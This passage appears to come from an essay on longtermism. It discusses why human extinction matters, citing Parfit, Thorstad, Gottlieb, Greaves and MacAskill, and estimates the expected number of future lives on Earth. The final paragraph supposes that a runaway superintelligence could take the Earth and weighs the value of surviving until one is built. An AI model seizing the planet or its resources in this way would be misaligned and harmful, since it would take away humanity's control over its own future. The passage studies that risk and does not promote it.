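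Extinction would also end things that outlast any one person. Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent of humanity. Thorstad lists several reasons other philosophers have given for agreeing: projects would never be finished, every nation, culture and family would end, and there would be no more art, science or music. A woman who spends her life restoring a forest, or recording a language with six speakers left, is counting on people being there afterwards, but she isn't counting on them having the resources of distant galaxies.

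People could also have a very long future without leaving Earth, which should remain habitable for about another billion years. At 10 billion people per century, that would be 10¹⁷ lives. Gottlieb, following Greaves and MacAskill, assumes a 1 percent chance of lasting that long, which gives 10¹⁵ expected lives. Thorstad's constant risk of 20 percent per century would reduce the expected future to four centuries and 40 billion lives, still five times the number of people alive now.

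A runaway superintelligence could also take the Earth, so this future depends on the superintelligence sparing the planet or never being built. Life on Earth would need only one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light. If humanity had a 1 percent chance of keeping that much for the full billion years, each percentage point added to its chance of surviving the period before superintelligence would be worth 10¹³ lives on Earth, even if every other star in the reachable universe were wasted.
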